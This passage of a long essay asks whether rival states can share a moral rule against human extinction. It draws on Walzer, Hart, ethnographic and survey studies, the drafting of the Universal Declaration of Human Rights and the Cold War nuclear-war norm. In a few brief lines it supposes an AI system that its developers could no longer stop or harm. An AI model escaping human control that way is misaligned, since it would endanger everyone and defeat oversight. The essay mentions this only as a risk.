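Alfano and colleagues admit the overcounting. They note that the moral words were about as frequent in the new societies as in the original 60, and infer that the seven rules are about as common there too. This inference is reasonable, but it makes the larger study depend on the smaller one, so studying 256 societies instead of 60 is less of an improvement than it seems.

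The low figures are probably underestimates. Societies with more pages in the archive tended to show more of the seven rules, so a missing rule may only mean that no ethnographer mentioned it. It matters more that the readers found no society in which any of the seven was considered bad.

This is good evidence that moral rules recur, but the study coded none of Walzer's prohibitions as such. In a comment printed with the study, the psychologist Paul Bloom objected that it left out hitting people, which he would expect any community in the world to condemn. Curry and colleagues replied that on their theory harm is not a basic moral category. They said people condemn an unprovoked attack but approve of punishment, and predicted that people would see some harm in conflicts between groups as morally neutral. If that prediction holds, the shared rule against violence does not cover such harm,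 and rival states would need it to.

The numbers are also consistent with both Walzer's view and the view that all moralities share a foundation, since a shared foundation would also produce similar rules everywhere. Walzer's view gets more support from differences the researchers noticed but could not measure in how societies ranked the same rules. Some societies seemed to put family before group and others group before family, and revenge seemed to be an overwhelming duty in one place but to matter less than keeping the peace in another. The philosopher David Wong, also commenting on the study, gives an example from within Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi said that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father.

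### Obedience and outsiders

Deference to superiors is one of the rules that recur. Human readers found it praised in 35 of the 60 societies, slightly more than the number that praised bravery, and condemned in none. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer who describes the Zulu ideal of a good man or woman as including obedience, respect for elders and submissiveness. So the rules that recur need not be liberal. A ruler who tells people that they owe him respect can appeal to something about as common as anything the marchers in Prague appealed to. Walzer can leave deference off his list only because he bases the list on people's complaints rather than their customs.

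The rule about property, which appears in nine societies out of ten, needs similar care. Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, and that the things owned included other people, so the rule is compatible with slavery.

Many of the rules also apply only within the group. The instructions for the human readers gave going to war for one's group as an example of loyalty to it, and described the rule against theft as forbidding stealing "from your group at least". Alfano and colleagues found several peoples who admired theft from outsiders. One ethnographer reported that the Bedouin considered taking an enemy's cattle an exploit to be proud of. Neither study tested for a rule about humanity as a whole, so their results cannot show that one exists.

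An experiment gives some idea of how far moral concern reaches. Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, read short stories to 237 adults in two indigenous South American societies, three rural communities in Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia, a Ukrainian village, and two Californian cities. In the stories a man steals from a stranger, beats his wife, rapes a woman he does not know, or commits some other plain wrong. On average 95 percent of listeners judged the acts bad or extremely bad. The researchers then asked the listeners to judge each act again, supposing that a local authority had said it was not bad, that it had happened long ago, or that it had happened far away in another society.

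In all seven societies, people judged the wrongs less severely when they were distant in time or place. In four of the seven, they also judged them less severely when an authority approved. The other three showed the same tendency, but the effect was too small to rule out chance. These judgments became milder without reversing, so people still considered rape wrong when it happened abroad. The finding about authority matters for any rule that governments interpret, because it suggests that officials can make a harm seem less serious by saying that it isn't serious.

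Narrow sympathies don't make people indifferent to extinction, however. Someone who cares about nobody beyond her own village still has every reason to oppose it, since her village would be destroyed too. But her reason supports only the demand "you must not destroy us", while governments profess a broader rule, that nobody may expose anybody to destruction. Similarly, the Israelites' complaint about their own slavery fell short of a rule against enslaving anyone.

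### How bad people think extinction would be

Psychologists have only recently begun to ask people directly about human extinction. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed members of the British and American public and a group of Oxford students. In a first American sample of 183 people, 78 percent said that human extinction would be bad, and most felt strongly that somebody needed to prevent it.

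Their main question came from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit asked whether the difference between the first and second outcomes is larger than the difference between the second and third. If the deaths matter most, the first difference is larger, because it involves four times as many deaths. If the loss of every future generation matters more, the second difference is larger, because humanity can recover from losing 80 percent of its people but not from extinction. Parfit thought the second difference was much larger and expected most people to disagree.

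They did. Among those who had ranked the outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of the American one thought that the second step was larger. Other participants answered altered versions of the question, and more of them agreed with Parfit:

- When the victims were zebras, the share rose to 44 percent in Britain and 35 percent in America.
- When the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody, it was 47 percent in Britain. The American figure, 29 percent, was not clearly different from the original result.
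- When the question reminded people that survivors could go on to a long future, it was 50 and 39 percent.
- When the question promised survivors a long future without war, crime or depression, it was 77 and 67 percent.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and think little about the long run. Most respondents, then, condemned extinction as they would an enormous massacre. In terms of the four questions, they agreed that the harm was wrong but differed about why, which affects what counts as the harm. Someone who objects to the deaths will see a war that kills most of humanity as almost the same as extinction, while for those who object to the lost future, a painless end in which people stop having children is just as much a catastrophe.

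These respondents were British and American, and two such similar countries can't show that a judgement recurs. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, added a Chinese sample of 143 people. Seventy percent of the Chinese respondents said extinction within the next hundred years would be bad, as did 69 percent of the Americans who answered the same question. Nine percent of the Chinese respondents and 6 percent of the Americans said it would be good, and the rest said it would be neither good nor bad.

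The median estimate of the probability of extinction this century was 15 percent among Chinese respondents and 5 percent among Americans, though with samples of this size the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had expected the Chinese estimate to be lower, because people in collectivist societies may worry less about technology and be more hopeful about the future.

Support for preventing extinction is weaker when people have to weigh it against other aims. When the researchers asked Americans about extinction by itself, 63 percent agreed that reducing the risk should be governments' very highest priority. A different group of Americans ranked it sixth among eight public aims, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The typical American said the chance of extinction would have to reach 30 percent before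 preventing it should come first, and the typical Chinese respondent said 40 percent.

These thresholds do not seem to guide people's priorities much. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Answering this question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but made no measurable difference to how people weighed extinction against hospitals and schools.

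### What a poll in China can show

A sample of 143 people from an online panel can't represent China's population, and it leaves out everyone who doesn't answer online surveys. The survey asked about extinction from any cause, so a respondent who thought it likely may have been picturing a nuclear war or a pandemic. The Chinese figure therefore doesn't measure how much people in China fear artificial intelligence.

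Censorship is a further difficulty, but how much it distorts answers depends on the question. Nobody gets into trouble for saying that the end of humanity would be bad, so respondents had little reason to hide their views. They would have more reason if a pollster asked whether their own government's AI programme was reckless, or whether foreign inspectors should be allowed to judge it. For sensitive questions, researchers sometimes use a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with one risky statement added, and ask only how many each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who accept the risky statement, without anyone having to say whether they accept it.

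A list experiment can recover opinions that people conceal, but not the opinions they would have formed if they had been free to read and argue. Someone may sincerely believe that AI is under control because she has seldom heard anyone say otherwise. Her honest answer is then a poor guide to what her society would conclude from its own morality after an open debate. Polls under censorship are therefore most useful on questions that the government has left alone, and human extinction in general is probably one of them.

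### A harm that nobody remembers

Even if people everywhere now say that extinction would be bad, it is unclear how they could have learned this in the way Walzer describes. He holds that general moral laws are "learned from experience", and he writes in *Thick and Thin* that humanity has "members but no memory".

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so nobody can have learned that it is wrong in the way the Israelites learned that bondage is wrong. Extinction would also leave no one to make the complaints from which Walzer compiles his minimum. Walzer does not draw the conclusion himself, but these premises imply that a rule against extinction would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps from philosophers reasoning about the value of the future, which is the kind of source he distrusts.

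The history of the idea adds to the difficulty. Coleman and colleagues observe that the secular notion of human extinction dates only from the Enlightenment, when new sciences such as geology and demography made it thinkable. Schubert and colleagues describe extinction as a common theme of myth and scripture, but in many of those stories somebody survives, as Noah's family does. Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826) comes closer to depicting extinction, though one man survives to narrate it.

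A defender of Walzer can reply that people have known harms very like extinction. Massacres and epidemics have killed whole peoples, ending everything the victims knew. A rule against killing everybody would be the rule against massacre applied at the largest scale. Walzer's 2019 afterword to *Thick and Thin* points in this direction, although its subject is war. According to Law & Liberty, he argues there that the rules of war are the best example of minimal morality across history, and that they rest on the right to life and to self-defence.

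The surveys give this reply some support. If most people condemn extinction because of the deaths, they are extending a judgement they already had about massacres and need no new principle. Walzer also does not require first-hand experience. Some of the viewers who understood the signs in Prague had only heard stories about tyranny.

Massacre is a poor model for some catastrophes, though. A massacre has a perpetrator who means to kill, while an AI system might cause mass death because its developers were careless or could no longer stop it. Epidemics are a closer model. In 1377 the city of Ragusa, now Dubrovnik, ordered travellers from places with plague to wait a month outside before entering. The travellers meant no harm and most were probably healthy, but the rule forbade exposing the city to danger. A norm against AI catastrophe has to work much more like that rule than like a ban on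 murder.

The reply fails at one point, because every disaster that people remember left someone to remember it. Thucydides, an Athenian, recorded how Athens destroyed Melos in 416 BC, killing the men and enslaving the women and children. People can learn from such disasters that killing a whole people is terrible, but not what would be lost if there were no other peoples left. Most of the British and American respondents overlooked that further loss until someone pointed it out.

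The afterword also leaves unclear who holds the right to self-defence. Law & Liberty reports Walzer's admission that it can be hard to say which collective does. A nation at least has candidates, such as a government or a people in arms. Humanity has neither, so its right to defend itself would in practice belong to whichever states claimed to act for it.

### Hart's rival explanation

The British legal theorist H. L. A. Hart offered an account of recurring rules that depends much less on memory. In *The Concept of Law* (1961) he argued that any workable society must have rules restricting violence, theft and deceit, and called these the "minimum content of natural law". He did not derive them from God or from human dignity. He assumed only that people on the whole want to go on living, and added five plain facts about them:

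- They are vulnerable, so anyone can be killed.
- They are roughly equal in strength, so that nobody can dominate the rest alone for long.
- Their altruism is limited.
- Food, clothing and shelter are scarce.
- Their understanding and strength of will are limited, so some will break rules that serve everyone's interests, including their own.

Hart stressed that these facts give people who want to survive a reason to adopt such rules, and do not merely cause them to do so. If humans had shells that protected them from one another's attacks, the most obvious reason for the rule against killing would disappear.

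Peri Roberts had asked Walzer why moralities overlap, and whether the answer would justify anything. Hart has a reply to both questions. His account also explains a norm against extinction more easily than Walzer's does. People who want to survive, and who understand that some technology could kill them all, can see that they need a rule against it before anyone has suffered the harm, whereas Walzer's account seems to require a precedent.

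Hart's account also has gaps. He accepted that a society can deny the minimum protections to some of its members, as slave-owning societies did, so the need to survive does not by itself produce a rule that covers everyone. The wish to survive is also a wish about oneself and one's own society, and it need not extend to humanity as a whole. About a quarter of the Americans surveyed by Coleman and colleagues thought human extinction neither good nor bad, though presumably most of them want to survive themselves.

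The assumption of rough equality causes more trouble. Hart himself noted that it does not hold between states, and thought this was one reason international law can't rely on organised force as domestic law does. A strong state may believe it could survive a catastrophe that would destroy its neighbours, which would give it less reason to accept limits. The assumption would also fail between people and an AI system they could no longer control, since they might be unable to harm it.

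The ethnographic evidence fits both Hart's account and Walzer's, because both predict rules about violence and property almost everywhere. On Hart's account, officials who want their country to survive can work out the rule against catastrophe for themselves, and officials in different countries should arrive at much the same rule. On Walzer's, each government will base the rule on the disasters its own people remember. A government whose people remember an invasion will look for an enemy behind the catastrophe, one whose people remember an epidemic will ask who was careless, and one whose people remember a civil war may fear disorder more than enemies or carelessness.

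## The Universal Declaration of Human Rights: one text, different reasons

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in Paris on 10 December 1948. Its thirty articles cover torture, fair trials, speech and religion, as well as work, schooling and social security. The Assembly's 58 members included liberal democracies, communist states, a kingdom under Islamic law and a country that had just begun to introduce apartheid, yet none voted against it. The Declaration was not a binding treaty and set up no court.

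These governments drew up a list of rights without settling why people have them. If thin morality were a foundation, one might expect the governments to have settled that first.

### UNESCO's inquiry and Maritain's anecdote

UNESCO, the UN's new agency for education, science and culture, tried to start with the reasons for human rights. In March and April 1947 it sent a questionnaire on the principles behind them to philosophers, politicians, scientists and religious thinkers. The UNESCO Courier's *Human Rights* (2018), an issue that reprints some of the answers, reports that UNESCO sent between 150 and 170 questionnaires and received about sixty replies.

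UNESCO published a selection in 1949, with an introduction by the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain. He reported that at a meeting of a UNESCO national commission, someone was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed "on condition that no one asks us why". Maritain also warned that the agreement would run into trouble once people had to rank the rights and decide how one limits another.

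The replies only partly support the anecdote. The Chinese philosopher Lo Chung-Shu explained that early translators had struggled to find a Chinese term for "rights" and that the usual one literally means "power and interest". Confucian ethics taught duties to one's neighbour rather than rights, but it also let the people overthrow a cruel ruler, because Heaven "sees as our people see". The Indian political scientist S. V. Puntambekar took ten freedoms and virtues from Manu and the Buddha, and argued that freedoms without matching virtues would bring chaos. Leonard Barnes, a British critic of colonialism, came closest to Walzer. He called liberty the cry of people in bondage and equality the cry of those who suffer discrimination, so a list of rights would reflect the frustrations of whoever wrote it.

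Others saw no agreement. The Italian philosopher Benedetto Croce thought that liberals and totalitarians disagreed too deeply, and that any compromise text would be "empty or arbitrary". Harold Laski, a British socialist, predicted that a declaration written in individualist terms would fail.

In *Letters to the Contrary*, the anthropologist Mark Goodale reconstructed the inquiry from archives in Paris, Chicago and Houston. The 1949 book contained 30 replies and an essay on Soviet rights that UNESCO had paid for. Goodale found 22 more replies, and letters from people explaining why they refused to take part. The American lawyer Morris Ernst, for example, thought the time for general resolutions about liberty had passed. The book also left out the anthropologist Melville Herskovits, who held that people are free only when they live as their own society defines freedom.

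The UNESCO inquiry did not guide the drafters either. The UN Commission on Human Rights, which Eleanor Roosevelt chaired, discussed the inquiry's report in December 1947. Most members had not known the inquiry existed, and the commission voted 8 to 4 against distributing the report to governments.

Historians rediscovered the survey in the late 1990s, after several Asian governments had challenged human rights as Western, and some scholars took it as proof that every culture already contained human rights. Goodale is right to call that conclusion implausible, because UNESCO chose whom to ask, fewer than half of them answered, and the book omitted some of the dissenters. The survey still shows that people could support similar protections for reasons that had little in common, and that some serious people would not speak of rights at all. Walzer had assumed that others could translate a Western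 list of rights into their own terms. Lo did so, but he also showed how badly the word "rights" fitted.

### How God and nature left Article 1

The second sentence of Article 1 in the Commission's draft described human beings as "endowed by nature with reason and conscience". When a committee of the whole General Assembly took up the draft in October 1948, Brazil proposed to begin that sentence with "Created in the image and likeness of God", according to the United Nations' *Recapitulation of amendments to article 1 of the draft Declaration* (1948).

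Charles Malik of Lebanon chaired the committee. He was a philosopher and an Orthodox Christian, and he thought that rights rested on natural law. P. C. Chang, the Chinese delegate, was an educator and playwright who had studied with John Dewey in New York. Roth writes in *P. C. Chang and Charles Malik* that their philosophical differences made their exchanges fruitful.

The delegates did not hear "by nature" as a neutral substitute for God, as Walzer's denial of a neutral moral language would suggest. The minutes in the United Nations' *Ninety-Sixth Meeting* (1948) show that the Belgian delegate moved to delete the phrase, warning that it would start long philosophical arguments. Cuba's delegate did not want the text to imply that reason came from nature rather than God. Malik answered that the Commission had never meant an outside giver of any kind, and he suggested changing the order of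 the English words.

Chang supported the deletion. He reminded the committee that China's people made up a large part of humanity and had ideals unlike those of the Christian West, such as good manners and consideration for others. He said he would not propose mentioning manners in the Declaration, and he hoped his colleagues would show equal restraint by withdrawing their metaphysical amendments.

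Time reported that Brazil gave way after objections from the Soviet Union, Britain, China and India. The committee then deleted "by nature" by 29 votes to 4, with 9 abstentions, according to Columbia University's *Article 1*. Chang also wanted to delete "reason and conscience", but Malik insisted that the article should state what distinguishes people from animals, and those words stayed. National History Day's *The Origin of Human Rights* quotes Chang telling the committee that believers could still find the idea of God in the article's opening, and that people with other ideas could accept it too.

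The word "conscience" came partly from Chang. At an early drafting session in 1947, he asked for a term to express *ren*, the Confucian virtue of being mindful of other people, and the drafters tried to convey it with "conscience". A Christian is more likely to read the word as an inner voice that answers to God. Both readings survived because the text allowed either one.

The word "born" was harder to leave open. Chang disliked it because it recalled Rousseau. The Soviet delegate, Alexei Pavlov, objected that under feudalism people had plainly not been born free and equal. In *Article by Article*, Johannes Morsink quotes Pavlov's view that equality of rights depended on "the social structure of the state". René Cassin of France insisted on keeping the word, and it remained. Pavlov's objection had practical consequences beyond a disagreement about reasons. If equality comes from the state,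 a citizen has little to appeal to when the state denies it.

### What the abstainers objected to

Forty-eight governments voted for the Declaration and eight abstained: the Soviet Union, Ukraine, Byelorussia, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Yugoslavia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Two UN members were absent. Most of Africa and parts of Asia were still colonies and had no vote.

The Soviet delegates argued that rights could not exist apart from the state, and that the text neglected national sovereignty. They had also wanted to deny freedom of speech to fascists. Saudi Arabia objected to equal rights in marriage and to the right to change one's religion. South Africa, whose National Party had won power that May with a programme of apartheid, complained that the text went far beyond the fundamental rights mentioned in the UN Charter. In committee, its delegate had questioned the reference to dignity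 in Article 1, arguing that dignity was a broader concept than a right.

Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Pakistan all appealed to Islam but took three different positions on the right to change religion. According to the United Nations (1948) record of the final debate, Egypt's delegate accepted freedom of thought, conscience and religion but had reservations about the right to change religion. He said his country's limits came from Islam and, unlike racial restrictions, did not offend the universal conscience. Egypt voted in favour. In the same record, Muhammad Zafrullah Khan, Pakistan's foreign minister, cited the Koran in defence of conversion. Khan belonged to the Ahmadi movement, which Pakistan's parliament declared non-Muslim in 1974.

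These disputes were about what the rights covered. A Muslim and a secular liberal could give different reasons for religious freedom and still protect the same person. But if one state takes religious freedom to include leaving Islam and another doesn't, the second treats as a criminal a convert whom the first would protect.

### Subsistence first

The government that sent Chang to Paris lost the Chinese civil war within a year. In November 1991, two years after soldiers fired on crowds in Beijing, the communist government that replaced it published a white paper on human rights. There it ranked the right to subsistence above all others, arguing that a person who can't stay alive has no use for the rest. It described the hunger and foreign domination China had suffered before 1949, and treated national independence and social stability as necessary for subsistence.

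The first step of this argument is hard to dispute, and the Declaration includes a right to food, clothing and housing. The later steps give the government more discretion, because if stability protects subsistence, the state can describe a protester as a threat to everyone's food supply. Maritain had expected this dispute over how to rank rights, and the Declaration does not settle it.

In April 1993 Asian governments met in Bangkok to prepare for a world conference on human rights. Their Bangkok Declaration reaffirmed the 1948 Universal Declaration and called human rights universal, but added that one must bear in mind "national and regional particularities" and different histories, cultures and religions. It also stressed non-interference and opposed using human rights for political pressure or as a condition for aid. As in Prague, not everyone in these societies shared their government's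 reading. Asian campaign groups had met in Bangkok a few days earlier and declared that defending human rights did not infringe anyone's sovereignty.

The Singaporean diplomat Bilahari Kausikan argued that the extent of people's rights depends on their history. Aryeh Neier, a founder of Human Rights Watch, conceded that traditions interpret rights differently but, as Goodale describes the exchange, saw the argument as a sophisticated defence of authoritarian rule. The political scientist Jack Donnelly tried to accommodate both points. *Neither Relative nor Universal* (2008) summarises his view as holding that the concepts of human rights are largely universal, while societies differ more over how to understand and implement them. That view would accommodate much of what the Bangkok Declaration claims about culture, but not obviously its claim about non-interference, which concerns who may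 criticise a government, whatever its culture.

### Other voices within the same traditions

In a 1997 lecture, the Indian economist Amartya Sen answered the argument from Asian values. He pointed out that Confucius advised a disciple to tell his prince the truth even if it gave offence. In the third century BC, the emperor Ashoka had inscriptions made urging respect for other people's sects, and the Mughal emperor Akbar defended religious tolerance in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still active in Europe. Sen did not claim that these men were modern liberals. He noted that ancient authors, in Greece as well as Asia, often valued freedom without valuing it for everyone. To those who ranked subsistence above liberty, he replied that no substantial famine had occurred in a democracy with a fairly free press, whereas tens of millions starved in China around 1960, when nobody could report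 the failure of official policy.

Walzer made a parallel case in *Universalism and Jewish Values*, a lecture transcript published by the Carnegie Council (2001). He was answering Orthodox Jews who reject human rights much as the defenders of Asian values do. Earlier Jewish reformers had replied by quoting the Bible's noblest lines, but he thought this too easy because they "simply picked the nicest passages and ignored everything else". He looked instead at how Jews had dealt with outsiders. The prophet Amos condemns neighbouring kingdoms for massacre, deportation and broken treaties, but not for idolatry, and one of the crimes is against a people other than Israel. Medieval rabbis taught that Jews must obey the law of the kingdom they lived in, but that a tax on Jews alone, or a king's seizure of someone's field, was robbery, not law. They also ruled that nothing forbidden to gentiles could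 be permitted to Jews, so gentile morality could shame Jews into stricter conduct. Walzer mentions the ban on polygamy that rabbis adopted around the year 1000, partly because their Christian neighbours already had one.

Walzer calls this "low-flying" universalism, because people work it out through contact with their neighbours rather than from first principles. He admits its limits. The rabbis kept Jewish religious law out of the king's control, but as far as he knows none of them claimed the same freedom for other minorities.

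His complaint about picking the nicest passages can also be made against Sen, since Ashoka and Akbar were unusual rulers. But neither lecture has to show what most Asians or most Jews have believed. A government that calls liberty foreign to its people is making a claim about their whole tradition, so a few strong voices for liberty within that tradition are enough to refute it, though not to make the government listen.

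### The four questions

To explain why the harm is wrong, Malik could appeal to human nature, Chang to consideration for others and Pavlov to the structure of society. The drafters avoided settling the question by deleting the words "by nature" from the draft of Article 1.

*What counts as the harm?* John Humphrey, who ran the UN's human rights division, found fairly wide agreement on how to define the traditional liberties in *The Universal Declaration of Human Rights* (1949). He thought the controversy had moved to what people may demand from governments beyond being left alone. The quarrel over the right to change one's religion shows that he overestimated the agreement on liberties, but he was right about the controversy. When the UN turned the Declaration into treaties in 1966, it needed two, one for civil and political rights and one for economic, social and cultural rights. The United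 States has ratified only the first, and China only the second.

*What may be given up to prevent a catastrophe?* The white paper would let states delay liberties until they had secured subsistence and order. Sen's point about famine suggests that this would defeat its own purpose. The Declaration lets states limit rights to protect morality, public order and the general welfare "in a democratic society". Communist governments were already calling themselves democracies by 1948, so they could read this clause as covering their own limits on rights.

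*Who judges that it has occurred?* In 1947 the Commission on Human Rights decided that it had no power to act on complaints, although letters were arriving from all over the world. That October the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, petitioned the UN about the treatment of Black Americans. The Soviet Union wanted the UN to take up the petition, and the United States opposed this. Authoritarian states were therefore not alone in being reluctant to accept an outside judge. The UN later set up committees to examine states' records, but they can't compel a government to change anything.

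That left the judging largely to people without power. Hoover's *Rereading the UDHR* describes an approach that treats human rights less as settled universal law than as contentious claims that movements press against authority. Czechoslovakia, which had abstained in 1948, ratified both treaties in 1975, and the founders of Charter 77 cited them against the government. One of the Charter's first spokesmen, the philosopher Jan Patočka, died in March 1977 after long police interrogations.

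## Avoiding nuclear war: one sentence read in Washington, Moscow and Beijing

The American president, Ronald Reagan, and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met for the first time in November 1985, in Geneva. Their joint statement records their agreement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" (Reagan Library, 1985). The leaders of the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France repeated the sentence in January 2022, and the American, Russian and Chinese leaders did so again in November 2026.

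The norm against nuclear war is as close as rival regimes have come to jointly professing a survival norm, a rule that no one may expose humanity to destruction. Thirty years before Geneva, one of these governments did not accept even the sentence that states it.

### Mao's arithmetic

In November 1957 China's leader, Mao Zedong, spoke in Moscow to delegates from 68 communist and workers' parties. China had no nuclear weapons yet and relied on the Soviet Union's. According to the *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong’s Speech* (1957), he said that a nuclear war might kill a third of the world's 2.7 billion people, and that this estimate was probably too low. He called this very frightening but said that even losing half of humanity would not be so bad, because imperialism would be gone, the whole world would be socialist, and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred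 years. He had made this argument to Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, and found him more pessimistic.

Mao wanted fifteen years of peace, in which he hoped China would overtake Britain in steel. He was not recommending a war, and he assumed that the imperialists would be the ones to attack. Nor did he reject a norm against extinction, because his argument depends on humanity surviving and recovering. He denied that a nuclear war would destroy humanity, and he thought the triumph of socialism could make up for the dead.

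Some Americans also thought a nuclear war could be won. In their 1980 article "Victory Is Possible", the strategists Colin Gray and Keith Payne argued that the right weapons and defences could limit American deaths to about 20 million, few enough for the country to recover.

The Soviet leaders came to find Mao's view alarming. In July 1963 the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, the Central Committee of the CPSU (1963), answered a letter from the Chinese party with an open letter in *Pravda*. The Soviet leaders objected that a nuclear bomb would kill millions of workers along with the capitalists, and asked whether the Chinese had consulted the workers of the capitalist countries before promising them a beautiful future on the ruins. The Chinese party replied that Moscow had distorted the Chinese position and was too frightened by American threats to support revolutions.

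Both governments also had national interests at stake. That August the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain signed a treaty that banned all nuclear tests except those underground. Beijing complained that it left American stockpiles untouched, and that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had refused in 1959 to give China a sample bomb. The Soviet government condemned nuclear war, but it answered that the treaty also left it free to test underground, build more weapons, and use them against imperialists who unleashed a war.

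### Coexistence as class struggle

Soviet leaders had inherited Lenin's doctrine that imperialism makes war inevitable. In March 1954 the prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said that a new world war would mean the end of world civilisation. His colleagues thought this defeatist, since socialism was supposed to win, and within weeks he was saying that only capitalism would perish. Khrushchev, who had helped to oust Malenkov, then moved towards his view, telling a party congress in 1956 that war was no longer inevitable.

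The new doctrine was peaceful coexistence, which the party programme of 1961 called a specific form of class struggle. It meant that capitalist and socialist states should avoid war but keep competing by economic, political and ideological means. The doctrine also allowed the Soviet Union to arm revolutionary movements abroad. An American who took "peaceful coexistence" as an offer to leave each other alone had misunderstood it.

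In 1986, a year after Gorbachev came to power, a new edition of the party programme dropped the description of coexistence as class struggle. That October he told a group of foreign writers and intellectuals that the interests of humanity came before those of any one class, and he credited the idea to Lenin. Lenin had written in 1899 that the interests of social development stand higher than those of the proletariat, though he was not thinking of peace with capitalists. In *Perestroika* (1987), Gorbachev said that the value he chiefly had in mind was human survival.

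Gorbachev's colleagues argued about this in public. In July 1988 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told Soviet diplomats that the struggle between the two systems was no longer the decisive tendency of the age. Yegor Ligachev, the second most powerful man in the party, replied in a speech in Gorky on 5 August. He insisted that international relations have a class character, and that saying otherwise would confuse the Soviet people and their friends abroad. He accepted that humanity had common problems, but denied that solving them required slowing the struggle for liberation. At the end of September Gorbachev moved Ligachev from overseeing ideology to overseeing agriculture.

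Ligachev could reasonably claim to be defending the tradition, but Gorbachev could draw on it too. On the first page of the *Communist Manifesto*, Marx and Engels say that a class struggle can end in "the common ruin of the contending classes", and a Marxist who thought nuclear weapons had made that outcome likely could oppose nuclear war in Marxist terms. Walzer's account leads us to expect this kind of change. A society's members can argue from what they already believe to a norm they share with a rival, without first adopting a neutral morality. They also borrow ideas from other societies. Soviet physicists and doctors had discussed the effects of nuclear war with Western colleagues for decades, and in the 1980s scientists on both sides calculated that smoke from burning cities could darken and cool the earth.

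### Conviction or pressure

Many historians and political scientists doubt that moral argument had much to do with the Soviet retreat. By the mid-1980s the Soviet economy had almost stopped growing, the armed forces were taking a huge share of its output, and the army was stuck in Afghanistan. In 1986 the price of oil, a main Soviet export, collapsed. Meanwhile, Reagan was building up American forces. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in a 2000 article that these pressures account for most of the retreat. Such pressures also give a government a strong motive to conclude that a contest it can't afford is out of date.

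Robert English replied in 2002 that reformers around Gorbachev had held such views long before the crisis, and that other leaders would have responded to it differently. Malenkov's speech supports him, since it came when Soviet power was growing. Lenin's conduct in 1918 also supports him. Lenin gave up vast territory to Germany at Brest-Litovsk because he could not go on fighting, and he defended this as a breathing space in the class struggle. Gorbachev could have presented arms control the same way, and Ligachev would have had little to object to.

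Russia's later conduct also makes it hard to believe that pressure alone determined the result. In 1982 the Soviet Union promised not to use nuclear weapons first. In 1993 Russia, much poorer and with a weaker army, withdrew the promise because it needed nuclear weapons to make up for that weakness. So economic and military decline accompanied less reliance on nuclear weapons in the 1980s and more in the 1990s.

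Pressure probably explains why the reformers got their chance in the 1980s, while their beliefs explain much of what they did with it. Walzer can accept this, since he thinks people make moralities in response to vulnerability. But it makes the norm harder to rely on, because the next government can drop a reading that its predecessor adopted under pressure.

### What each government takes the sentence to allow

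American governments combine the sentence with deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate, and so treat a nuclear arsenal as a means of keeping the rule. The United States also promises to defend its allies with nuclear weapons, and it has never ruled out using them first, for example to stop a conventional invasion. American society has been more divided than its governments. In June 1982 up to a million people marched in New York to demand a freeze on nuclear weapons, and in 1983 the country's Catholic bishops accepted deterrence only on strict conditions, as a step towards disarmament.

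The 2022 statement includes the idea of deterrence. In TRANSCEND Media Service's text of the *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), the five leaders follow the famous sentence by saying that nuclear weapons, for as long as they exist, should "serve defensive purposes, deter aggression, and prevent war."

The English sentence says that a nuclear war must never be "fought", but the official Russian text of 2022 uses a verb that means "unleashed", as did the Soviet parliament's resolution welcoming the Geneva summit. A state that retaliates is fighting a nuclear war but has not unleashed one, so, taken literally, the English sentence rules out retaliation and the Russian one doesn't. The difference has caused little trouble because American governments have never taken the English literally, but it shows how easily a norm can change in translation.

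Beijing reads the sentence as an argument for promising no first use. China made that promise in October 1964, on the day of its first nuclear test, and has never withdrawn it. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* says that China's 2025 white paper on arms control proposed the same policy for all five powers. Critics answer that nobody could enforce such a promise, since a government could break it within hours. Chinese officials also say that the United States and Russia must reduce their much larger arsenals first.

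No first use allows China to build more weapons if they are for retaliation. It had between 100 and 200 warheads in 2006 and more than 600 in 2026, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute in RTVE's *Rusia abre la puerta a un diálogo sobre "los riesgos nucleares"* (2026). Someone in Washington may see this growth as preparation for a war that China thinks it could win. Someone in Beijing can answer that a small arsenal might not survive a first strike, which would leave China unable to keep its promise to retaliate.

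The readings conflict most directly over missile defence. Reagan thought a shield against missiles would make nuclear weapons useless, but Gorbachev thought it made war more likely, because a country with a shield could strike first without fearing retaliation. At home after Geneva, according to the National Security Archive (2005), Gorbachev stressed the sentence about nuclear war and played down the quarrel over the shield, while Reagan claimed a victory because he had refused to give the shield up. Forty years later the quarrel has resumed. GDN Online reports that in May 2026 China and Russia jointly condemned President Trump's planned Golden Dome, a system of interceptors on the ground and in space, as a threat to strategic stability.

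### From the INF Treaty to Shenzhen

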